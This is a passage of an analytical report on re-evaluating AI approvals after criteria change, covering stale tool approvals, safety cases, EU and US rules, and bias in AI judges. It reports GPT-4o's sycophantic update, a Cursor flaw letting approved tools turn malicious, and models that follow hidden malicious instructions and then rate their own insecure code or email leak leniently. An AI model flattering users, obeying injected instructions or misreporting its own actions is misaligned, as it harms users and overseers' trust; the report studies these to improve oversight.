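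The alternative is to check, each time somebody relies on an approval, whether it was made under the current version of the criteria. That catches the 60 missed outputs when somebody next uses them, and nobody spends time on approvals that are no longer in use. But if every difference in version triggers a review, reviewers will have to look at thousands of outputs that the change didn't affect. The check also doesn't cover copies outside the system, such as a reply that a pharmacy has printed on a leaflet.

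Bhadane and colleagues combine the two. In one of their examples, an insurance agent approves a payout of $4,800 under a rule that requires senior review for payouts of $5,000 or more. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. Their software invalidates the approval when the estimate arrives, and checks it again just before payment. If a third estimate brought the loss back to $4,800, the old approval would remain invalid and the claim would need a new decision. This seems right, because whatever changed the estimate may also have changed other parts of the case.

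In the scripted cases, 23 actions should not have gone ahead, given how the cases ended. A system that checked only at the time of approval let 15 of them through, while the combined method let one through. The combined method made more work for people, who had to decide on 33 percent of proposed actions instead of 12 percent. The authors deliberately made the simpler system unable to check twice, and they acknowledge that a policy check just before payment could catch many of the same changes.

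Even a last-minute check takes time, so an approval can expire before the system acts on it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this effect in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. After a delay of eight simulation steps, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of the initially correct approvals were no longer correct. They tested a rule that estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change. If a network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets, now loses 6 percent, and that figure has been changing by half a percentage point per step, the approval should last about eight steps. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8 percent, though blocking more actions may account for some of the improvement. A sudden jump can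 still make an approval expire sooner than estimated. For slower approvals, the same reasoning suggests setting early review dates for systems that only just passed.

### Permissions that outlive what they permitted

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets users approve external tools for the agent. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported that an approval remained in force after somebody changed what the tool would run. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, explained that Cursor tied the user's trust to the tool's name. A harmless tool could become malicious without any warning or new prompt, according to *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, thirteen days after the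 report, and now asks for approval again after any edit to a tool's configuration, even an added space.

The fix ties each approval to the exact configuration the user approved. When the user approves a tool, the program stores a fingerprint of the tool's configuration with the approval. Before each use, it computes the fingerprint again, and if the two differ, it asks the user for approval again. Software teams have similar rules for code review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends a setting that dismisses approvals when a developer adds new code, since the developer could otherwise get one version approved and submit another. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes extending this protection to cases where the proposed change stays the same but its "merge base", the code it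 starts from, changes after the review.

A fingerprint can reveal changes only in the content it was computed from. For the saved npm test rule, it would have to cover the project file that defines the command and any scripts that file calls. Tools on somebody else's server are harder to cover because their code isn't on the user's computer. *ETDI* (2025) warned that programs using such tools typically don't check the full definition again after the first approval, and *MCP-38* (March 2026) reported that they still did not alert users to changed definitions. Even checking the definition again would miss a change to the tool's code if the supplier left the definition the same.

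If every added space triggers a new approval prompt, people will probably start approving without reading. A program can prompt less often by converting content to a standard form before computing the fingerprint, so that layout changes don't affect it. But the conversion must remove only harmless differences, and in some programming languages a space changes what the code does.

For important actions, checking that the exact content matches what was approved may not be enough. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. If the company blocks the supplier before the agent acts, the approval should no longer count, even though the instruction is the same. The researchers' software therefore ties each approval to the current state of the task and to the policy, gives it an expiry time, and lets the agent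 use it only once. It also compares the result with what was approved, because a correct command can have unauthorised side effects, such as an automatic notification. On 206 business tasks, it allowed every clean execution and stopped every incorrect change the researchers tried. A standing permission can't be single-use, but it can expire after a set time or when the criteria version changes.

### Why withdrawn certificates keep working

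Website certificates show how hard it can be to withdraw an approval once it has been issued. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address, then signs a certificate that browsers accept as proof. The signature covers the certificate's exact content, so any alteration can be detected. But if the authority revokes the certificate, the website still has a copy with a valid signature, and each browser has to receive notice of the revocation separately.

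A browser can take days to learn that a certificate has been revoked. Certificate authorities publish lists of revoked certificates or answer queries about single ones, and industry rules let a browser rely on such an answer for up to ten days. Many browsers have also accepted a certificate when they got no answer, because a failed server would otherwise have made working websites unreachable. An attacker who can block the query can therefore keep a revoked certificate in use.

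Authorities may also hesitate to revoke. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, discovered that a bug had made it skip a required check for about three million certificates then in use. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million in time and let most of the others expire, because revoking them would have broken many websites. The risk was limited because its certificates last only 90 days. In April 2025 the industry body that sets the rules voted to cut the maximum lifetime of all such certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

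An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid most of this delay because every request passes through a system it controls. It has no such control over a model whose weights people have downloaded. It also has none over an agent's permission stored on a customer's computer, unless the program checks with the company or the permission expires automatically.

### Safety cases as maps of what depends on what

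A model's release depends on many findings, and a safety case shows how they fit together, which a list of clauses doesn't. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. That claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results or other evidence. When a premise changes, a reviewer can follow the argument upwards to see which conclusions lose their support.

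*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts. The example's main claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. One argument for this is that, on 200 synthetic bids, a person and the AI scored inconsistently 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. The other is that 2.8 percent is below an agreed limit of 5 percent.

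If the government lowers the limit to 2 percent, the argument from the limit fails, but the comparison still holds. If somebody discovers an error in the 3.0 percent figure for human pairs, the comparison fails, but the argument from the limit still holds. If the government replaces GPT-4o with another model, both arguments lose their evidence. The reviewer also needs to know whether the main claim requires both arguments. If it does, losing one invalidates the approval. If either is sufficient, the approval can stand with less support.

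Lee and colleagues suggest keeping a safety case valid through a series of updates by arguing that each version is no worse than the one before and that performance indicators stay within limits set in advance. The comparison with the previous version is weaker if that version's approval is in question, because the same doubt then applies to the new version. Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each make a system half a point worse, none of them by a statistically significant amount, leave it five points worse. A developer can guard against this by comparing every version with one fixed, properly evaluated version as well as with the previous one.

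Research on updating safety cases for the most capable AI models started late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed when and how to update them after release among the open questions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for release, written once development is over. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An unmaintained safety case becomes what safety engineers call "shelf-ware", or "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision already made.

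Other critics doubt the safety-case method itself, and Feakins and colleagues discuss two of their objections. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to badly made safety cases, since a proper one gathers evidence of risk throughout the system's life. This reply works in principle, but a company with a release date still has a motive to look for evidence that supports its argument, and regular updates don't remove that motive.

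Lee and colleagues want safety cases made of modules that developers can update independently. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting the argument into parts, such as a separate case for a model's initial training, because the stages of development affect one another. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a change in one module can undermine another that has no recorded link to it, and a reviewer who follows the map will keep an approval that no longer holds. A developer can look for missing links by re-running, after each change, a few tests that the map marks as unaffected. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the map is missing a link.

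## What may stay in use while re-evaluation is pending

After a team invalidates an approval, it has to decide what happens to the system until a reviewer re-evaluates it. The wait can be minutes for a chatbot's stock reply, or more than a year for a product that an outside laboratory has to test. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | What it costs | Risk it leaves | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
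| Continue unchanged | Nothing at first | All of it, for as long as the review takes | The likely harm is small and reversible |
| Continue for a fixed period | A review that has to finish on time | All of it until the deadline, and beyond if managers extend it | People depend on the system, and nobody knows of an actual failure |
| Restrict use | The functions or users that the team cuts off | Whatever the restriction misses | The doubt concerns particular subjects, users or tools |
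| Return to an earlier version | The improvements made since, and the work of switching | The earlier version's own faults, including any that nobody tested for | A recent update caused the trouble |
| Suspend | The whole benefit of the system; users may turn to something worse | Copies outside the developer's control keep running | The possible harm is severe or irreversible, as OpenAI feared when it suspended frontier work in 2026 |

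The best choice depends on how likely the system is to fail the new criteria, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot is worth 100 points a day to its users but does 2,000 points of harm a day if it fails the new criteria. If p is the chance that it fails, leaving it alone is worth 100 − 2,000p points a day. Blocking questions about children's doses gives up 15 points of benefit and removes 80 percent of the harm, so it is worth 85 − 400p. The previous build provides 90 points of benefit and has a 4 percent chance of failing just as badly, so it is worth 90 − 80 = 10 points, while suspending the chatbot is worth 0.

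If p is below about 0.9 percent, the company should keep the chatbot running unchanged. Between 0.9 and about 19 percent it should block the questions about children, and above 19 percent it should restore the previous build. Suspension is the best choice only if p is above about 21 percent and the previous build's chance of failing is above 4.5 percent. The company therefore needs a good estimate of that chance, which the old approval may not provide. Like the rule for ordering reviews, this calculation is a poor guide to rare disasters.

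### Going back to an earlier version

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

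OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. A developer that hasn't kept its previous version ready to run would presumably need longer.

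The update had passed its review. Its scores on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch based on the positive signals from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

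The earlier version hadn't been approved under these new criteria either. Its release process had no sycophancy test, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Going back to an earlier configuration restores its approval if the system is the only thing that has changed. Here OpenAI had also learned that its criteria were incomplete, which cast doubt on every version it had approved under them.

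OpenAI still had good reasons to prefer the earlier version. It had watched that version in use and considered its responses more balanced. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This evidence suggests that the earlier version was less sycophantic than its replacement, which is enough to justify restoring it temporarily but doesn't establish that it was acceptable. The natural next steps are to run the new sycophancy tests on the restored version and to record its return as a temporary approval with an end date. OpenAI's account of the episode mentions neither.

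### The EU AI Act

European law treats a change to the system very differently from a change to the rules. Under the EU AI Act, if a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the current user keeps the modified system. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)* summarises the definition as a change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43, according to the text in the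 Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the rule on new assessments still applies.

A provider can often keep an unchanged system in use after the rules change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended several dates, and the table reflects those changes.

| What the rule covers | Start date | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, if made for that purpose or lacking reasonable safeguards | December 2, 2026 | No exemption |
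| Marking of AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026 | Until December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Until August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
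| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Until August 2, 2030 |

The EU gives existing systems no extra time where it considers the harm intolerable, and four months where providers have to adapt their software. Most existing high-risk systems get an open-ended exemption. Recital 177 of the original AI Act treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

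The high-risk exemption covers a type of system, including copies not yet sold. Suppose a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in the EU on December 1, 2027. It can keep selling new copies for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A rival that launches an equally good tool one day later needs the assessment before its first sale. The amendments also widened the exemption, because they delayed the start date of the rules for hiring tools by 16 months and the cut-off for existing systems moved with it.

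For general-purpose models, by contrast, the deadline arrives whether or not the developer changes them. Updating a model may not bring its deadline forward, either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which anything a provider develops from the same initial training run remains the same model. A model put on the market in July 2025 and updated a dozen times since would therefore seem to keep its 2027 deadline.

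### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In METR's example framework, which is based mainly on the Code, a hypothetical developer reviews its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if a material change could make the framework inadequate. The developer repeats the full risk assessment of a model before release and whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. It also repeats the assessment if it changes its decision to accept the risk or if the assumptions behind that decision change. The trigger for changed assumptions is the important one here because a new threshold or a discredited test could set it off even if the model stays the same.

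OpenAI applies the Code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When new doubts require OpenAI to update a model's safety report, it first completes a new risk assessment. The framework sets no deadline for that assessment and doesn't specify whether the model stays available in the meantime. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still keep a model in use after it has stopped believing the model's safety case.

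OpenAI treats the six-monthly update for its most capable models as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that will soon be surpassed, but it leaves a gap, because customers may go on using the older model long after its successor arrives. By then the older model is no longer among the most capable, so the six-monthly check doesn't apply to it, and only the general duty to respond to new grounds for doubt remains.

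California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has committed to recording such changes and its reasons in a public log within that time, and to presenting them to a committee of its foundation's board. The developer doesn't have to list the models it approved under the old version or explain why they may stay in use. The public may also learn of new criteria up to 30 days after the company starts using them. A developer could fix both problems with little effort by publishing, at the time of each change, a list of the affected approvals and an interim decision on each.

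### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the makers of AI medical devices obtain approval for some changes before they make them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI software two years later. With its application, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

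- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan for changing its software, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the software still detects at least 92 percent of the cases in a fixed test set. If a retrained version detects only 90 percent, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The authorised version stays in use, so no separate interim arrangement is needed.

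The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance works similarly. Both cover changes to the system while the criteria stay fixed. If doctors concluded that 92 percent was too low, the plan would not help, because the authorised version would fail as well. AI developers could plan for that case too, by stating at approval how long the system may run after the criteria tighten, with which restrictions, and what happens if nobody has re-evaluated it by then. These terms would be much easier to agree on before a product has customers.

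### Retiring certificates for cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts a system's data. US federal agencies must use modules certified to a government standard. The Secretary of Commerce approved a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and NIST, the US standards agency, stopped accepting new applications under the old one, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set September 21, 2026 as the date the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would move to a "historical" list (the schedule on the same page has September 22).

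"Historical" is a useful status between valid and withdrawn. NIST's *Validated Modules* says agencies shouldn't put a historical module into a new system but may still buy it for an existing one, and each agency decides whether the risk of continued use is acceptable. A revoked certificate can't support any claim of compliance. Cryptography that never had a certificate ranks lower still, because NIST regards it as no protection at all, according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Historical status ends an agency's right to rely on the old certificate alone without declaring the module unsafe, and invalidation should do the same.

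NIST also moves a validation to the historical list after five years unless the vendor renews it, under a policy that took effect in February 2017. A module that depends on another moves to the list when the other does, even if its own validation has not yet expired. Reviewers need to trace the same kind of dependency between AI approvals.

Despite seven years' notice, reviewers couldn't keep up. In July 2026, 285 modules were in active review for FIPS 140-3 and 234 more were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. A provider whose new module was still waiting for a certificate could switch to a different module that was already certified. It could also stay on the old module or move to the new one before it was certified, but in both cases it had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP declined to recommend any of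 these options.

The queue can also delay security improvements. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added encryption designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, but its module wasn't certified until November 2026, about 19 months later. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 validation records covered the new algorithms. An organisation that may use only certified modules can therefore be stuck with older encryption while the public already has something better.

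An earlier retirement came with more detailed instructions. In July 2022 many modules became historical because NIST had tightened its rules on how two parties agree on a secret key. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) told cloud providers what to do:

- If a replacement was already in testing, the provider could keep the old module and record that it was waiting for the vendor.
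- If a replacement was still in development, the provider had to check for known exploits, meaning working methods of attack. If it found none, it could keep the module but had to submit a plan and timeline for approval.
- If it did find one, it had to record an open risk and "consider" moving to another module.
- If no replacement was planned, an existing service had to submit a plan for moving to another module. A new service whose assessment wasn't complete had to redesign first.

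This is a sensible way to sort cases, except that a known exploit calls for a stronger instruction than "consider". For a model in doubt, an AI developer could similarly ask whether anyone has shown a real failure, whether a replacement is on its way, and whether the use is new.

### Arguments for and against grandfathering

Grandfathering lets something approved under old criteria continue without meeting the new ones. A transition period does this for a limited time. The usual argument for both is that people invested relying on the old rules, so changing them without warning would be unfair. The EU makes a version of this argument in its amendments, which describe the four months allowed for marking AI content as time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

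Reliance is a good reason for giving people time, but not for exempting them permanently. Providers of hiring tools have known the main requirements since 2024, and the new start date gives them until December 2027. The argument is even weaker for a developer's internal approvals, because the company relied on its own judgement, although its customers can still object that they relied on it too.

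Continuity is a stronger reason, because stopping a system can also do harm. If agencies had to remove every historical module at once, some would have to shut down services or run them with unvalidated encryption. NIST avoids this by allowing purchases for existing systems. But continuity justifies serving only people who already depend on the system, not signing up new customers. On this point NIST's rule is better than the EU's, which lets a provider keep selling an exempt system to anyone. An AI developer copying NIST's rule would have to limit the permitted tasks as well as the customers, because existing customers of a general-purpose chatbot can start using it for something new without telling anyone.

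The argument from review capacity has the best evidence. With more than 500 modules waiting, a strict cut-off would mostly have punished vendors for the length of the queue. The EU likewise postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But a shortage of reviewers justifies delay only while somebody is working through the backlog, and the riskiest systems should be reviewed first. AI companies have less of an excuse when they do the reviewing themselves, since they can hire more reviewers or release fewer models.

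The most obvious objection to exempting older systems is that known risks persist. If regulators changed the criteria because they had discovered a danger, an open-ended exemption leaves that danger in place for everyone who uses those systems. Regulators seem to accept this objection when the harm is extreme, which is why the EU's new bans exempt no existing systems. They are more tolerant when the harm is less severe. FedRAMP let providers keep a module with a known exploit as long as they recorded it. A hiring tool that would fail the EU's new requirements may stay on sale indefinitely, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

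Grandfathering also helps incumbents. The two hiring tools launched a day apart are an extreme case, but FedRAMP's 2022 instructions also favored existing services. An existing service could submit a plan in cases where a new one had to redesign. Some advantage is unavoidable if continuity matters, because only existing services have users to protect. An end date limits the advantage, but the EU has set one only for systems intended for public authorities.

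The most worrying objection for safety engineers is that owners may keep old systems unchanged to avoid review. Under the EU's rule, a provider loses its exemption if it significantly redesigns a system, even if the redesign makes the system safer. A provider that finds a deep flaw in an exempt hiring tool can patch around it and stay exempt, or fix it properly and face a full assessment. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will choose the patch. The FDA weakens this incentive by approving planned improvements in advance through a change plan. NIST's five-year expiry also weakens it, because a vendor's certificate will lapse even if the vendor leaves its module unchanged.

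The arguments for keeping systems in use during re-evaluation justify a transition period that has a fixed end, covers only existing uses and excludes systems with a demonstrated serious failure. They don't justify the EU's open-ended exemption. A developer that adopts such a transition should also let a system stay in use for its remaining time after a safety fix.

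## Keeping earlier verdicts out of the new review

An organisation can re-evaluate an item by asking an AI judge again in the same conversation where it gave its verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested how often this changes the verdict. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two public collections of test requests. The judges changed 2 of 200 decisions when the researchers sent the same prompt again, and none when asked in neutral words to reconsider. But they changed 49 percent of decisions when the researchers argued for the rejected answer, and 74 percent when the message claimed that experts disagreed.

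Part of this effect came from always arguing against the judge's first choice. When the researchers picked the answer to argue for without regard to that choice, 19.4 percent of decisions flipped, and the judges moved towards the answer being argued for no more often than after a neutral request. In the harsher test, 64 percent of the reversals that the researchers could check moved away from the answer that people preferred, so most of these do not look like corrections. The judges reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, so their confidence did not help to identify the unreliable ones.

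If a team reopens an old conversation and mentions that the approval is in doubt, the judge may therefore reverse it more because of the message than because of the item. The experiment measured the general quality of answers, not their safety, and both judges are old models as of late 2026. It also can't show whether seeing its earlier answer makes a judge more likely to repeat it when the request is neutral, because the same prompt gave almost the same results in a new conversation. Other experiments have isolated that effect.

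### How an old verdict reaches a new judge

Starting a new conversation closes only one of the routes by which an old verdict can reach a judge. For the pharmacy chatbot's replies, the routes would be:

- The file shows the approval, for instance in a status field that reads "approved, May 2025".
- The written reasons give the verdict away even after somebody deletes the status. "The dose matches the packet" makes sense only as a reason for approving.
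- The judge's own earlier answer stands higher up in the same conversation.
- The judge's software stores notes from past reviews and loads them into every new session.
- A search for precedents returns similar replies along with their old verdicts.
- The grading instructions include worked examples that somebody labelled under the old criteria.

### Verdicts shown in the file

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Sometimes the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading instructions, and sometimes it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and a "prior score", which was a random number below the pass mark. With these details, average scores fell for seven of the eight models. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for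 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 points for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers added several details at once, so the prior score may not explain the whole drop. The result concerns general quality, since the texts were summaries, stories, code reviews and factual answers.

Their second experiment is closer to re-evaluating old verdicts. It used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against content rules. An older classifier had misjudged 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 when it did. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had judged correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it adopted the wrong label for 17 of those 167. Checking messages for prohibited content is a modest kind of safety judgement,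 though these data come from one company and one judge.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of code with a known vulnerability and 435 harmless counterparts. They sometimes told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and sometimes mentioned no earlier analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for the vulnerabilities was 28 percentage points higher when the code was marked "VULNERABLE" than when it was marked "SAFE", and LLaMA 3.3's was 41 points higher. GPT 5.2's was 9 points lower, mainly because the "VULNERABLE" label made it report fewer problems. Since the direction of the bias differs between models, a team can't correct for it by adding a fixed allowance.

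Vaguer wording helps only partly. Averaged across five models, the effect of a reassurance shrank from 11.1 to 4.1 percentage points when the prompt said the code had "passed" security checks instead of calling it "SAFE". Softening the wording of a warning did not change its effect.

Withholding the old verdict is safer than telling the judge to ignore it, because withholding works whether or not a particular judge is susceptible. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested such a warning with GPT-4.1. On the marketing messages, it stopped the overall loss of accuracy, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still changed to the wrong label. On a summary that the model scored from 0 to 5, the warning didn't reduce the drop in score, and telling the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment on code in which removing unverifiable comments protected the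 judge better than telling it to distrust them. It also cites a contrary result, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, but that test had only 100 samples.

### The judge's own earlier answers

AI agents often check their own work, and they rate it more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models rate identical actions in the original conversation and in a new one. In a test of code corrections, ratings from a new conversation scored 0.99 at separating working code from failing code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same response in which it wrote it, and 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question.

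The bias also affected safety judgements. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve their own insecure code, written after they followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak 0 out of 10 for risk, although it rated the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation. The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own output, while telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably reduce the bias.

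An agent's tendency to keep its own verdict differs slightly from leniency towards its own work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this tendency with factual questions. The model Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then chose again. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent of the time when that answer was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. It also overreacted to contradiction when its first answer was hidden. Opposing advice then moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify, which fits the reversals that Dutta and Moharir observed.

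Seeing the first answer made no significant difference when the prompt attributed it to a different model. But showing a judge an old verdict may still be unsafe even if somebody else gave it. In the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, most judges shifted their scores even though nobody told them that the earlier scores were their own.

### Memory, precedents and worked examples

Starting a new conversation does little to keep earlier verdicts out if the software reloads material from past reviews. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that work in several steps, describes judges that turn earlier evaluations into lists of failures or templates for criticism for use on later cases. A template made before the criteria changed may reflect the old standard even if it contains no verdict that a reviewer would think to delete. Leftover memory in the system under review is a separate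 problem.

The moderation system in *Case as Judge* decides on a new item by finding precedents that are similar enough and counting each one's current label as one vote. No AI model checks the result. Suppose the pharmacy company has raised its age limit for dose advice from 12 to 16, and seven precedents match a reply about a 14-year-old. Moderators have relabelled three of them, but the other four are still labelled "allowed", so the reply passes by four votes to three.

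Worked examples in a prompt are a less visible source of old verdicts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared prompts based on a full policy with prompts based on past decisions by moderators of Bluesky, a social network. When given past decisions, Gemma 4 caught 92 percent of violating posts instead of 67 percent, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42 to 31 percent. Gemini barely changed. The Bluesky decisions weren't out of date, so the experiment shows only that examples can change verdicts substantially. If a team updates the policy text but leaves the old labels on the examples, the judge receives contradictory instructions, and the team can't be sure which it will follow.

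### Human reviewers

Earlier verdicts also influence people. In English breast screening, two specialists read each woman's X-rays, and the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the opinion made no difference.

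That second result is mildly reassuring for re-evaluating old approvals, where the reviewer would see an all-clear. But it may not carry over, because nearly all the women were healthy, so a first reader's all-clear gave the second reader little new information. The study was also observational, and its groups differed in more than whether the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. First readers recalled fewer women when their opinion was hidden from the second reader, and hiding it can't have caused that.

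In a randomised experiment reported in *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers each assessed one of 19 research papers. Learning that a similar conference had rejected the paper lowered their scores by an average of 0.78 points on a 10-point scale. They were judging academic quality rather than AI safety, and experienced reviewers might react less. Reviewers can also reuse the written reasons for an earlier verdict. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), some researchers recalled substantially revising a rejected paper and then receiving word-for-word copies of the old reviews from the next conference.

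### A clean review, step by step

The following procedure closes each of these routes. It works best for individual outputs, but a team can also apply it to the test answers used to approve a model's release.

1. Somebody who won't judge the items prepares them. This person copies the original item and the new criteria, and removes the old verdict, scores, reasons, reviewers' names and marks such as "resubmission" or "attempt 2". A chatbot's reply keeps the user's question and the earlier conversation, without which no judge could assess it.
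2. The preparer relabels precedents and worked examples under the new criteria, or leaves them out.
3. An AI judge starts a fresh session for each item, with its memory switched off and no access to the approval records. A human judge should be somebody who took no part in the first decision.
4. The preparer mixes past approvals with past rejections and new items, in random order. If the queue held only past approvals, a judge who knew this would know every old verdict.
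5. The preparer adds known cases whose correct verdict has changed under the new criteria, and some whose correct verdict has stayed the same.
6. The judge records a verdict with reasons, and the software locks the entry.
7. Only then does somebody compare the new verdict with the old one. If they differ and the change in criteria doesn't explain it, another reviewer judges the item from a clean copy.

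Step 3 needs a technical barrier because a reviewer with a difficult case and a long queue has a strong incentive to look at the earlier verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British screening software lets second readers reveal the first reader's opinion themselves.

Step 5 guards against a judge that ignores the new criteria. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 AI judges with altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 percent. With the ordinary definition, they were about as accurate as with no definition. A judge can therefore do well on familiar cases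 while following the standards it learned in training. If it gets only 7 of 20 cases right where the correct verdict has changed, its agreement with the old verdicts on other items is little evidence that it is applying the new criteria.

The same researchers partly fixed this problem by replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removing all mention of safety. The judges then adapted more than twice as well to the altered definitions.

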